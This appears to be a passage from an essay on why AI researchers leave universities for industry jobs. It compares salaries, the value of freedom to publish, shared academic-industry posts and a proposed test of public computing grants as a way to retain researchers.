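Researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than those who moved to another university, so as a rough calculation, a company would pay $163,000 to someone who could earn $100,000 at a university. If freedom to publish is worth 20% of the company salary to that researcher, the company job is worth about $130,000 to them, and the university still has to make up $30,000 with other attractions, such as tenure or the freedom to choose topics. The preference for freedom to publish hardly matters for the best-paid researchers. The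 top 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, and taking off 20% leaves about $1.55 million, four times what the top 1% earned at universities.

Credit for open work may therefore persuade an ordinary professor to stay, but not a star. Sanders and Schneier accept this, and recommend raising pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers while limiting its growth for prominent professors. That would help the younger researchers, who leave most often, but universities could lose more of the tenured professors in leading departments, whose departures seem to harm students most. A university with a fixed budget has to choose which group it would rather risk losing.

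Shared posts are the only remedy that many people have already tried. A third of the professors in Gofman and Jin's count kept a university post. Some of them would otherwise have left completely, so the university gained from the shared post, but others would have stayed full-time without the company's offer. The count can't separate the two groups, so it doesn't show whether shared posts keep people at universities or make it easier for them to leave.

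Public computing would be the easiest remedy to test, because programmes receive more applications than they can support and have to rank them. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one, and check how many in each group were still at a university five years later. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a clear difference would probably be due to the computing. Programmes would need to keep the names and scores of unsuccessful applicants, which takes little work if they start with the first round.
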